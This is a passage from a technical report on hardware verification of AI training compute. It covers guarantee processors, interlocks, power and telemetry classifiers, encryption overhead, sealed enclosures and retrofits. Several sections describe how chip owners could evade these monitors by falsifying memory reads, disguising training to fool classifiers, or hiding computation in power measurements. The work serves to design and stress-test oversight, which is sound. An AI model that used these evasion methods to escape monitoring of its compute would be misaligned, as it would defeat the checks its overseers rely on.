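If a message is long, A could keep computing after it has sent its log and let the new work influence the end of the message. To limit this, A's interlock could announce 2,100 operations instead of 2,000 and stop the transmission if A exceeds that number. The method may also miss work that leads to no message, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training examples.

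The larger weakness is that the protocol takes each accelerator's local count as given. Suppose the guarantee processor calculates that count from the declared operations, and an attacker can falsify what the processor reads from memory. In the first row of the table, A performs 2,000 operations but declares a smaller calculation of 200. When the guarantee processor reads A's memory to check, it receives numbers that fit the false declaration, so A's entry is wrong before anything reaches the network. After A's next 500 operations, the entry is 700 and C's certificate gives a total of 2,100. B and C cannot correct the entry because neither has a higher number for A.

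The interlock would still record that A, B and C exchanged data, so the owner could not present their work as three separate projects. Its clock would also let the Verifier limit how much work A could have done. If A can perform at most 100 operations per second and was on for 40 seconds, it performed no more than 4,000. The Verifier could use 4,000 in place of A's entry and conclude that the total was at most 5,400. This limit is loose, but the attacker cannot lower it through false memory reads.

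The interlock also holds the real data that A sent, so the attacker has to invent a false history that ends in the true output and fits any inputs that reached A through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne do not know how difficult this would be, and they ask whether designers could make the deception harder with every operation, so that an attacker could not succeed by altering the data in one place.

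### Reading memory over PCIe

A separate module would normally read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server. Nvidia lets other companies' devices do this without going through the server's main processor. An attacker might alter the data along the way. Petrie and Aarne leave open how to increase confidence in these reads, and whether instructions, timing or power measurements could confirm them. An enclosure around the whole route would keep out added hardware, but the accelerator could still return false data.

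They also ask whether moving the guarantee processor into the memory or onto the accelerator die would make a significant difference. A chiplet under the HBM would at least avoid the PCIe link.

Confidential computing poses a more immediate problem for a separate module. In April 2025, Nvidia's version blocked other companies' devices, which would include a guarantee processor, from reading memory directly. The H100 also switches off its performance counters in this mode, so a separate module would lose two of the five sources. If the owner turned the mode off to give the module access, the workload would lose its protection from the machine's operator.

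Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might have to relax the block anyway to make confidential computing efficient across several servers. Blackwell's NVLink encryption and Vera Rubin's rack-wide protection bring more of Nvidia's own components inside the protected area, but these features alone do not give access to a verifier that a rival state helped design. Nvidia would also have to let the accelerator authenticate the guarantee processor and grant it access. Otherwise, the memory checks would have to run on Nvidia's die.

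### Recognizing training from power and telemetry

A Verifier without access to memory could try to recognize training from its side effects. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and mistook about 3 percent of other work for training.

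They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier to detect it. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's internals. One tactic ran a copy of the classifier alongside the workload and switched to other work whenever the copy's output pointed to training. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on some of them, the classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of training disguised by related tactics left out of the retraining.

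Training on several accelerators was harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it under four disguises, on servers with up to eight accelerators. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the rhythm of NVLink traffic. Their nine readings do not include that traffic, so the classifier must have picked it up indirectly. The result is encouraging because a prohibited run would use thousands of accelerators, but all of these figures hold only if the owner cannot falsify the readings.

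An outside probe makes that assumption unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the accelerator updated the model's weights.

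They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three, and it caught at least 99 percent of training in three of the four cases. The exception mixed a lot of inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. There the classifier caught between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule that looks for the dip. Since they designed the rule for this disguise, it may work less well against an owner who knows about it.

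These classifiers may not transfer well to new workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguises caught all the runs that hid training beside inference, but it also labeled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other raised few such false alarms but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

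Kimpson's own method resembles the declared compute graph, because it checks whether the accelerator is doing the declared work. The Verifier first records the current that permitted workloads draw, then flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods with hidden training and detected all 188 hidden episodes in a day-long test, usually within seconds. The disguises were not designed to defeat it, and the test used one accelerator and a very small model. There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

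The method also depends on reference recordings that contain only declared work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run. It still detected ordinary training and raised no extra alarms on declared work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

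A meter for a whole facility would need even less access to the accelerators. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for a cycle, repeated about once per second, in which accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results. In simulations, the method found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes. An owner who varied the work in each cycle could hide up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. Small training experiments suggested that this disguise would require 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet confirmed the detection rates at a real facility.

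Ruiloba Portilla considers workload classification too coarse for most specific rules, because it cannot tell one kind of training from another. Ansari adds that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their computation patterns converge.

Enforcing a limit of 10^25 operations also requires counting them, and power draw is a poor way to do that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy of a 16-bit operation on Nvidia's older A100 varied by a factor of two, mostly because of the numbers being processed. An owner can choose numbers that need little energy for the declared work and use the energy saved for hidden work. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the accelerator's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden eight-bit operations run twice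 as fast as declared 16-bit ones. It is an upper bound, but the paper also presents a schedule that hid at least 41 percent.

Under the strictest assumptions, which include rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound fell to 5.9 percent. If that figure also held for the 10,000 H100s in the declared data center, the owner could still hide the work of 590 of them. Running at their peak rate, they would reach 10^25 operations in about 100 days.

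## The cost in speed, power, cooling and repair

A verifier that observes more of the workload has to handle more data. On an H100, an interlock under the memory would have to handle 23 times as much traffic as one on the PCIe route to the wider network. Any delay the memory interlock added would also slow the workload more, because an accelerator reads its memory far more often than it sends data to another server.

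### Encrypting the links

An interlock that only records traffic can sample it, but one that encrypts traffic has to process every byte. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work for AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and also reveals whether anyone has altered them. With a 256-bit key, it puts each byte through 14 rounds of about four operations, or roughly 50 operations. The check against alteration adds about half as many again, which brings the total to about 75. For NVLink traffic on an H100, the calculation is:

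900 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 operations per byte ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 3.4 percent

Encryption would take this share of the H100's peak computing power if the accelerator's own arithmetic units did the work. The table shows the same calculation for the other links and for Nvidia's Rubin accelerator. For Rubin, the calculation uses Nvidia's stated peak of 17.5 × 10^15 eight-bit floating-point operations per second in place of the H100's integer rate.

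| Link | H100 data rate | Share of H100's peak | Rubin data rate | Share of Rubin's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 TB/s | 11 percent | 19.2 TB/s | 8 percent |
| NVLink | 0.9 TB/s | 3 percent | 3 TB/s | 1.3 percent |
| Route to the wider network | 0.128 TB/s | 0.5 percent | 0.45 TB/s | 0.2 percent |

Petrie and Aarne's printed calculation for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory's data rate, but their result of 0.5 percent is correct for 128 gigabytes per second. At Rubin's launch, Nvidia gave higher data rates of 22 terabytes per second for memory and 3.6 for NVLink, which would make the shares about 9 percent for memory and 1.5 percent for NVLink.

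Rubin's shares are smaller because its arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as the H100's, while its NVLink connection is a little over three times as fast. An external interlock is no easier to build for Rubin, because it cannot use the accelerator's arithmetic units and needs its own circuits to handle 3 terabytes per second. By comparison, the modern NICs that Petrie and Aarne describe encrypt up to 100 gigabytes per second.

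Dedicated circuits can keep the delay short. Most of the work in AES-GCM does not depend on the data, so the interlock can do it in advance and combine the result with each byte as it arrives. If the interlock cannot keep up, it could authenticate only a random part of the traffic, which would take much less computation but would leave the rest unprotected.

Petrie and Aarne think developers could bear a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances and 5 percent under regulation. NVLink encryption on an H100 would fit within only the 5 percent limit, while on Rubin it might fit within the lower one. The encryption estimate includes only operations, not the time accelerators spend waiting for each other.

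### Measured slowdowns

Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts some of the same links, so its measured slowdowns give some idea of how much encryption slows a system in practice. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server of eight B200s with the mode on and off. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested eight H200s, from the Hopper generation, and eight B300s, a later Blackwell model.

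Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference. None of them works for Nvidia. Both companies have little reason to exaggerate the cost, which makes the high figures for training more believable.

| Workload | Accelerators | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Llama 3.1 8B | One H200 | 8 percent | Verma and Drean |
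| Inference, Llama 3.3 70B | One H200 | 1 percent | Verma and Drean |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | 18 percent | Verma and Drean |
| Low-rank adaptation, Gemma 4 31B | Eight H200s | 32 percent | Verma and Drean |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), adapted software | Eight B200s | About 3 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
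| Training, 41B model, 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 12 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 41B model, 8-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | About 20 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | 21 percent | Verma and Drean |
| Low-rank adaptation, Llama 3.3 70B | Eight B300s | 30 percent | Verma and Drean |

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance. Its detailed results show losses of 1 to 7.5 percent for inference with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on B300s. These losses are close to Asad and Grunseid's result for adapted software, but Nvidia's results do not cover training.

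Confidential computing hardly slows the arithmetic itself. Most of the loss comes from passing data and commands between chips. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found this for inference on the previous generation of GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the slowdown to the same path on B300s and an H200.

In confidential mode, each command from the server's processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid ran a small model, with 9 billion parameters, using vLLM, a program for serving language models. They found that each step of the model's output required about 185 commands. Together the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds, so the B200 produced a third less text per second.

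Software can remove much of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. It can also let the scheduler, which prepares the next step, proceed without waiting for each result to travel back to the server. With these changes, Asad and Grunseid cut the typical loss to about 1 percent or less for a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200. The loss was still up to 6.5 percent when both inputs and outputs were long.

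The slowdown is harder to fix when training on several accelerators, because they exchange results constantly. Asad and Grunseid measured a drop of about 10 percent in NVLink bandwidth for the exchanges used in training, and a fourfold delay for short messages. They attribute all of the lost training speed to encrypted traffic between accelerators.

Verma and Drean's results suggest a different cause. Each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though Hopper does not encrypt NVLink. They conclude that most of the delay comes from Nvidia's firmware preparing each exchange. Training also slowed about as much on Hopper as on Blackwell, though they trained different models on the two chips. If they are right, an interlock with its own encryption circuits might avoid much of the slowdown.

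### What the measurements mean for each placement

An on-die block would not always cause these losses. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already performs attestation outside confidential-computing mode, and firmware that counts operations does not have to encrypt anything. An agreement could reserve the slower mode for workloads that the Prover wants to hide from the machine's operator.

A separate module has less choice about what to encrypt, because every link that leaves its enclosure needs encryption. The training results are the closest evidence for that cost. To make up for a 12 percent loss, the owner of 10,000 accelerators would need over 1,300 more, an increase of about 13 percent. A loss of 18 to 32 percent would require 22 to 48 percent more, which exceeds the 20 percent that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to accept even with high-level political backing.

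Encryption also prevents network switches from doing some of the arithmetic. Accelerators that train one model together often need to add up their results, and an NVLink switch can do the addition as the numbers pass through. Nvidia says this can cut the traffic for these sums by up to half. Blackwell's switches lie outside the protected area and cannot read the encrypted numbers, so in confidential mode the accelerators must do the addition themselves. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the switches the keys, so that they can decrypt the data, add the numbers and encrypt the result. The Verifier would then have to trust the switches too.

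The measurements in the table come from single servers, but the declared data center would need 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder. Confidential mode on their system stops a NIC from reading the accelerator's memory directly, so the data must pass through both servers' processors. Nvidia says Rubin supports a newer standard for secure connections to other devices, which could remove this detour. Nvidia also claims "near-native performance" for a whole confidential rack, but no independent measurements of Rubin seem to be public.

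Confidential mode also disables the detailed profiling that engineers use to find slow parts of their programs, which makes the slowdowns it causes harder to fix.

Confidential mode's effect on electricity use depends on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that the mode does not increase an accelerator's power draw, because the accelerator uses less power while it waits. In their test of Qwen3-8B with standard software, power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, but output fell more sharply, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Energy per token therefore rose by 29 percent. In a test where the mode reduced throughput by only about 2 percent, energy per token hardly changed.

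### Circuits and design work on the die

The silicon for on-die verification costs little by comparison. A guarantee processor that matches one of Blackwell's 192 streaming multiprocessors would add about half a percent to the arithmetic circuits. If its power use scaled in proportion, it would draw about 6 of a B200's 1,200 watts. The 10,000 licensing blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would use at most half a percent of an H100's transistors, and only about 0.12 percent of Rubin's. Either design would fit within a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent.

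Even if the die has spare room, adding a security block could reduce the number of dies a vendor can sell. A vendor can often sell a die with a faulty multiprocessor by switching that unit off, but a faulty security block could make the whole accelerator unusable unless the design includes a second copy or can work without the block.

The design work also costs little per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, which would cost $5 million to $20 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Spread over a million accelerators, that is $5 to $20 each. Adapting the block to each accelerator design and testing it would add to this cost.

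Delay is probably the bigger expense for a vendor. If engineers find a serious flaw in an on-die block after production starts, they may have to change the masks for the whole accelerator and delay its release. They could correct a separate module or a chiplet without changing the compute die. But each module needs its own circuit board space, connectors and enclosure, while an on-die block is part of a chip the vendor is making anyway.

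### Getting the heat out

A B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which a sealed enclosure has to release without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne describe placing the enclosure's boundary either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier that added a thermal resistance of 0.01 degrees Celsius per watt would make a 1,200-watt chip run 12 degrees hotter, and the operator would have to cool it harder or run it more slowly.

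If the boundary goes around the cooler as well, air or liquid has to carry the heat across it. Air needs large openings. With a temperature rise of 10 degrees, removing 1,200 watts takes about 100 liters of air per second, but less than 2 liters of water per minute. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. But the foam would resist the airflow, so the fans would need more power.

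Coolant can cross the boundary in tubes, which could have a similar protective layer inside. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through a heat exchanger to a second loop outside. No coolant would cross the boundary, which leaves an attacker fewer openings. But the closed loop needs a pump, which is one more part that can fail inside the sealed enclosure, and its coolant has to be warmer than the coolant outside.

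Newer accelerators make some of these choices easier. According to Nvidia, Vera Rubin NVL72 uses only liquid cooling, and its compute trays have no fans. An enclosure around such a tray would need no air openings, and no fans would disturb the enclosure's radio sensors. However, Nvidia designed the system for cooling water that arrives at 45 degrees Celsius. If a heat exchanger at the enclosure's boundary added 5 degrees, the water would reach the chips at 50 degrees. The operator could supply colder water, but might then need chillers that the warm-water design is meant to avoid.

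Petrie and Aarne present these enclosures as design options and give no thermal test results. The enclosures' effect on cooling will remain uncertain until someone runs an accelerator at full power inside one.

### Repairing sealed accelerators

Accelerators fail often enough to make permanent sealing expensive. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted at a rate of about 20 times a year for every 100 accelerators. Many of these interruptions had causes other than a failed accelerator, such as software faults or planned maintenance. If slightly fewer than half of all the interruptions required a new accelerator, 9 percent of the accelerators would fail each year.

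That figure is an assumption, and it may be too high because some faults disappear after a restart and the H100 is no longer new. Nvidia says Rubin can test itself during operation and repair some faults in its on-chip memory, but the company does not give a failure rate. The table therefore also includes a rate of 2 percent. If failures are independent, the chance that all *n* accelerators in an enclosure last a year at the higher rate is 0.91^*n*.

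| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of a year without a failure, at 9 percent | At 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 percent | 98 percent |
| 8 | 47 percent | 85 percent |
| 72 | 0.1 percent | 23 percent |

At an annual failure rate of 9 percent per unit, a rack of 72 would have its first failure after about eight weeks on average. Even at 2 percent, about three-quarters of such racks would have a failure within a year.

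Suppose nobody could open an enclosure, and the owner replaced each one after its first failure. With 10,000 accelerators in enclosures of eight, about 660 of the 1,250 enclosures would fail in the first year at the 9 percent failure rate, and the owner would discard about 4,600 working accelerators. At 2 percent, the owner would still discard about 1,300 working accelerators, or 13 percent of the total.

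Sealing spare accelerators inside, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would avoid much of this waste. If 9 percent of accelerators fail each year, 11 of the 72 in a rack would have to be spares to give at least a 95 percent chance of keeping 61 working all year. The owner would have to buy 18 percent more accelerators than the work requires. At a 2 percent failure rate, four spares would be enough, and the owner would have to buy only about 6 percent more.

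Spares only postpone the problem, because at the 9 percent rate about 18 of the 72 accelerators would have failed after three years. Spares also don't help if a pump, power supply or switch breaks and stops the whole rack. The parties would therefore probably need a way to open a large enclosure.

Under supervised opening, inspectors from the other state could watch technicians open the enclosure, replace the broken parts and close it again. The declared data center would fill 139 racks, so visiting each rack every three months would mean about 11 openings a week. With four spares, a rack would have a 97 percent chance of lasting until the next visit, even at the 9 percent failure rate. The spares would add only about 6 percent more hardware, but inspectors would have to be at the data center almost all the time.

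Each opening is also an opportunity for an attack. A tamper-responsive enclosure would need a procedure to prevent it from destroying the accelerators when it is opened, and an attacker might learn to imitate that procedure. Before an opening, the devices should erase their keys. Afterward, the inspectors would have to check every replacement part, close the enclosure and register new keys.

Smaller enclosures can go to a supervised repair center, while the operator puts a replacement in the rack. The number of spare units then depends on how long repairs take. At the 9 percent rate, 10,000 accelerators would have about 900 failures a year, so a four-week repair would keep about 70 enclosures out of use at any time:

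| Accelerators in the enclosure | Accelerators out of use during repairs | Share of the 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 70 | 0.7 percent |
| 4 | About 280 | 2.8 percent |
| 8 | About 550 | 5.5 percent |
| 72 | About 5,000 | 50 percent |

The last row shows why racks would need repairs on site. With one accelerator on each sealed board, the cost of spares would stay within what developers might accept without regulation, but encrypting NVLink traffic could slow training. A sealed rack avoids that slowdown and still benefits from the switches, but it needs spare accelerators and frequent inspections. Costs would rise by 13 percent for the sealed board and by 6 percent for the rack, before paying inspectors. Both increases would exceed the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to bear under regulation.

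For Rubin, a sealed tray of four accelerators may be a better compromise. Nvidia designed the trays so that technicians can replace one while the rest of the rack keeps running, and the accelerators can already encrypt the NVLink traffic that leaves the tray. At the assumed failure rate, spare trays would add about 3 percent to the hardware. To keep the total overhead within 5 percent, encryption, cooling and the enclosure could together add no more than about 2 percent. The performance losses measured in training on Blackwell were at least five times that.

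## Fitting verification to chips already installed

A sealed tray designed for Rubin would not help verify the accelerators that data centers already use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. States that want an agreement on large training runs could add verification to these chips, wait until newer chips make them unimportant, or have their owners switch them off.

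### The size of the installed base

The figure of 20.2 million probably measures computing power in H100-equivalents, not the number of devices. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

A retrofit depends on the number of devices, which can be quite different from the number of H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 2.25 million AI chips, but these had the computing power of 1.36 million H100s because many were slower chips such as Google's TPU v5e. Newer chips have the opposite effect, since one Rubin accelerator counts as almost nine H100s at its stated peak rate.

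The total is also only a rough estimate of how many chips are running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery and does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that installation can take weeks or months after delivery, and that the Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's ownership data end in 2025, and total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that growth continued, the world would have the equivalent of about 67 million H100s by the end of 2026.

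Ownership is concentrated, which would help a retrofit. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If these five companies cooperated, a retrofit could reach most of it. But the retrofit would have to work with more than Nvidia's chips, since Google's TPUs alone provide almost a fifth of the total.

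Locating the accelerators is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million accelerators to a company, but that the facilities it had identified held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and owners could declare the others under an agreement.

### How long older chips would matter

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware adds one to four years for redesign to the 2.7 to 3.9 years older chips would take to lose importance. One year for the redesign looks optimistic. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but some sources give three years for a major change. Epoch AI's sales table lists the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022 and the first B200 sales in the fourth quarter of 2024, just over two years later. At that pace, a three-year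 change that Nvidia started in December 2026 would come too late for Rubin's successor. An agreement that had to cover every leading design would also have to wait for the slowest vendor.

How long older chips remain important depends on how fast total capacity grows. If every new accelerator has verification hardware from a certain date, and capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, the older chips' share of total capacity after *t* years is 1/*g*^*t*.

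| Growth in total capacity | New chips hold half | New chips hold 90 percent | New chips hold 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year, as since 2022 | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2.3 times a year, or doubling every 10 months | 10 months | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

The middle row uses the growth rate from the older Epoch AI analysis that Petrie and Aarne cite.

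New models take several quarters to replace old ones in sales. By the second quarter of 2023, three quarters after the first H100 deliveries, Nvidia was selling more than twice as many H100s as A100s, and by the end of that year 28 times as many. The change to Blackwell happened at a similar pace. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue.

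If this changeover takes a year, new chips would make up 90 percent of capacity after about 2.9 years at the faster of the two historical growth rates and 3.8 years at the slower one. These figures are close to Petrie and Aarne's range, so the newer data support their estimate as long as growth continues. They warn that growth may slow after 2030, when AI chips would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

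However, the estimate of when older chips stop mattering applies only to a race to build the most capable model. Under a fixed limit of 10^25 operations, older chips would still matter, because one percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, running at a third of their peak rate, could perform that many operations in less than a day. An agreement with that limit would have to account for older accelerators until they wore out.

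How long that takes is uncertain. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that exact figures are "a matter of controversy", and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Commercial contracts also keep chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long-term contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

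### Five ways to add verification

Petrie and Aarne describe several changes that would not require a new accelerator. Each gives the Verifier something different and depends on different companies:

| Route | Access it gives | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card in a PCIe slot | Its own measurements, and possibly the accelerator's memory | The data-center operator, and the vendor for memory access | An attacker could alter the memory reads |
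| Replacement NIC | Traffic to the wider network, and possibly the accelerator's memory | The operator, and the companies that supply the NIC and accelerator | It does not carry NVLink traffic |
| Replacement management module | Power use and other server readings, and possibly memory | The operator, and probably the server maker | It is off the data path, so false readings are easier to feed to it |
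| Enclosure around a tray or rack | No new data, but protection for other measurements | The operator, and inspectors when something breaks | Repairs require opening it |
| New firmware for processors on the die | The chip's internal state and memory | The accelerator vendor, which must sign the firmware | Existing chips have limited physical security, and their design is secret |

A PCIe card is probably the simplest addition. Each compute tray in an NVL72 has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be free. An operator could install a card without replacing anything, although the card would need power, cooling and a connection that lets it read the accelerator's memory.

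The management module is also easy to replace because the industry has a standard for it, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The standard puts the server's management controller on a plug-in card, so an operator can replace the controller without replacing the motherboard. The NVL72 version has the same electrical connections as the standard but is 10 percent smaller. The two could therefore share a circuit design, though they would need differently shaped cards.

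Replacing the NIC is more ambitious. Amazon uses its own network cards in its NVL72 systems, and its Nitro system relies on such cards to isolate customers' virtual machines from each other. This shows that a company other than Nvidia can supply the part and build security into it. But Amazon controls the network around its card, while other large operators have their own systems for configuring clusters and encrypting traffic. Petrie and Aarne think these operators could replace those systems with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost.

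Operators can add some on-die verification to existing chips by running new firmware on the small control processors already on the die. If the vendor signed the firmware and the accelerators' secure boot worked as intended, operators could install it on thousands of machines without opening them. Petrie estimates one year for licensing firmware, but a system that checks the whole workload would take longer to develop.

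A separate device can still depend on the chip vendor. A third-party card can read an Nvidia accelerator's memory only if Nvidia allows it. Petrie and Aarne expect changes to the NIC, the memory or the accelerator to need much closer collaboration than changes to the management module. They suggest that developers who expect little help work on less disruptive devices, though these would be less secure and less capable.

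Several companies make the components around an accelerator, and some of them could supply firmware themselves. A NIC maker, for example, could update the firmware on its own processors without waiting for the accelerator vendor. The Verifier would then receive evidence about network traffic but not about the arithmetic inside the die.

### What two to four years would pay for

Petrie and Aarne think an outside team could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan combines a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor in the NIC, records of each declared operation, and software that checks these records against the rules.

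Their separate estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, before anyone combines the parts:

| Part | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Study of existing NICs | 2 to 4 |
| New guarantee-processor block | 10 to 40 |
| Recording and checking declared operations | About 24 |
| Automated checks of the rules | At least 14 |

At $500,000 per person-year, the labor would cost about $26 million to $46 million. Chip manufacturing, test servers and integration would add to this, so the proposed budget seems plausible for development, though it would not pay for equipping the world's accelerators.

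The plan calls for an enclosure that reveals tampering and treats stronger resistance to attack as a lower priority. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop stronger enclosures anyway to protect their models from theft. Many parts of the project could proceed in parallel, but a NIC without an enclosure would still be open to physical attack.

The plan's retrofit estimate of two to four years assumes straightforward integration. Even if work had begun when the plan came out in April 2025, only the fastest case would have met its 2027 target. A project that started in December 2026 would reach deployment between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. If integration proves difficult, the accelerator vendors would have to build the hardware into new products, and the longer estimate would apply.

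Two inexpensive studies could show earlier which case is more likely. One would record how often accelerators need maintenance and how far operators could reduce it. The other would measure exactly when instructions run and memory changes, because the guarantee processor has to read each result before the accelerator overwrites it.

Fitting the devices would probably take much less time than developing them. The declared data center has 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. If each server took one technician two hours, ten technicians working 40 hours a week would finish in just over six weeks. Inspectors would need to watch the work and check the seals, which could double that time without changing the overall schedule much.

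Most of the chips to cover in 2028 will also be new. If capacity keeps growing at 3.3 times a year, accelerators delivered by December 2026 will make up 9 percent of total capacity in December 2028. A separate module would therefore be most useful if manufacturers could add it to new servers during assembly, before the accelerator itself changes.

### Prototypes and funding

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a goal of bringing every component to technology readiness level 7 or higher, which normally means engineers have shown that a prototype works in realistic conditions. The memo also expressed hope for prototypes by the end of 2025.

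In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power, but it covers only a small part of the design. In their report, the tamper-evident enclosure and the open guarantee-processor block were still proposals for future projects. A few months later, Baker and colleagues wrote that many verification technologies had "yet to be built or stress-tested".

Research in 2026 made progress on individual parts, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe and Götte and Scheuermann's mesh monitor, and TamperSec says it has an enclosure for AI hardware. None of this work shows a guarantee processor and an enclosure operating together on an accelerator under a real training workload, or surviving an independent attack.

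The three flexHEG reports that ARIA commissioned are design studies. The 2024 memo invited teams to propose anything from a design on paper to a complete demonstration. It was not a funding call, but it said that one or more funders would probably open such calls soon. A commitment to fund research would not show that a working device exists.

Governments could also create demand by buying the technology. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring tamper protection and attestation for chips in high-security government projects. But no existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, so an agency would have no precise requirement to put in its contracts.

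### Starting with weaker measures

Petrie and colleagues propose starting with confidential computing and a custom NIC that acts as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors would provide physical protection. Running these early systems would show how often the hardware fails and where its security is weak. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gives operators a vendor-run form of attestation, but without the NIC or seals.

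Once the design had been shown to work, governments could require it for certain uses, such as running export-controlled models in data centers abroad. The parts would then get closer scrutiny, and red teams could test them thoroughly.

If a serious AI incident led to an international agreement, the participating states would first extend existing verification systems to the data centers of leading AI developers, then to other data centers where those developers might run secret projects. Experts from each side would review the design documents and take apart a sample of the components. Meanwhile, an international body would develop a better design and supervise its production. Until the new hardware was ready, inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and espionage would help compensate for flaws in the early hardware.

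Petrie and Aarne suggest that circuits and code developed for a NIC could later carry over to integrated hardware. Developers could also use today's confidential-computing servers to write the software that checks workloads, long before a dedicated processor exists.

The early measures risk becoming permanent. Operators that have spent money on seals and custom NICs might oppose a second change, and governments might decide that a system without a known violation is good enough. A state that had found a way around the early hardware would have the strongest reason to delay its replacement. Petrie and colleagues observe that frameworks established early can shape a technology's development for decades. They use this to argue for starting soon, but it is also a reason to choose the first measures carefully.

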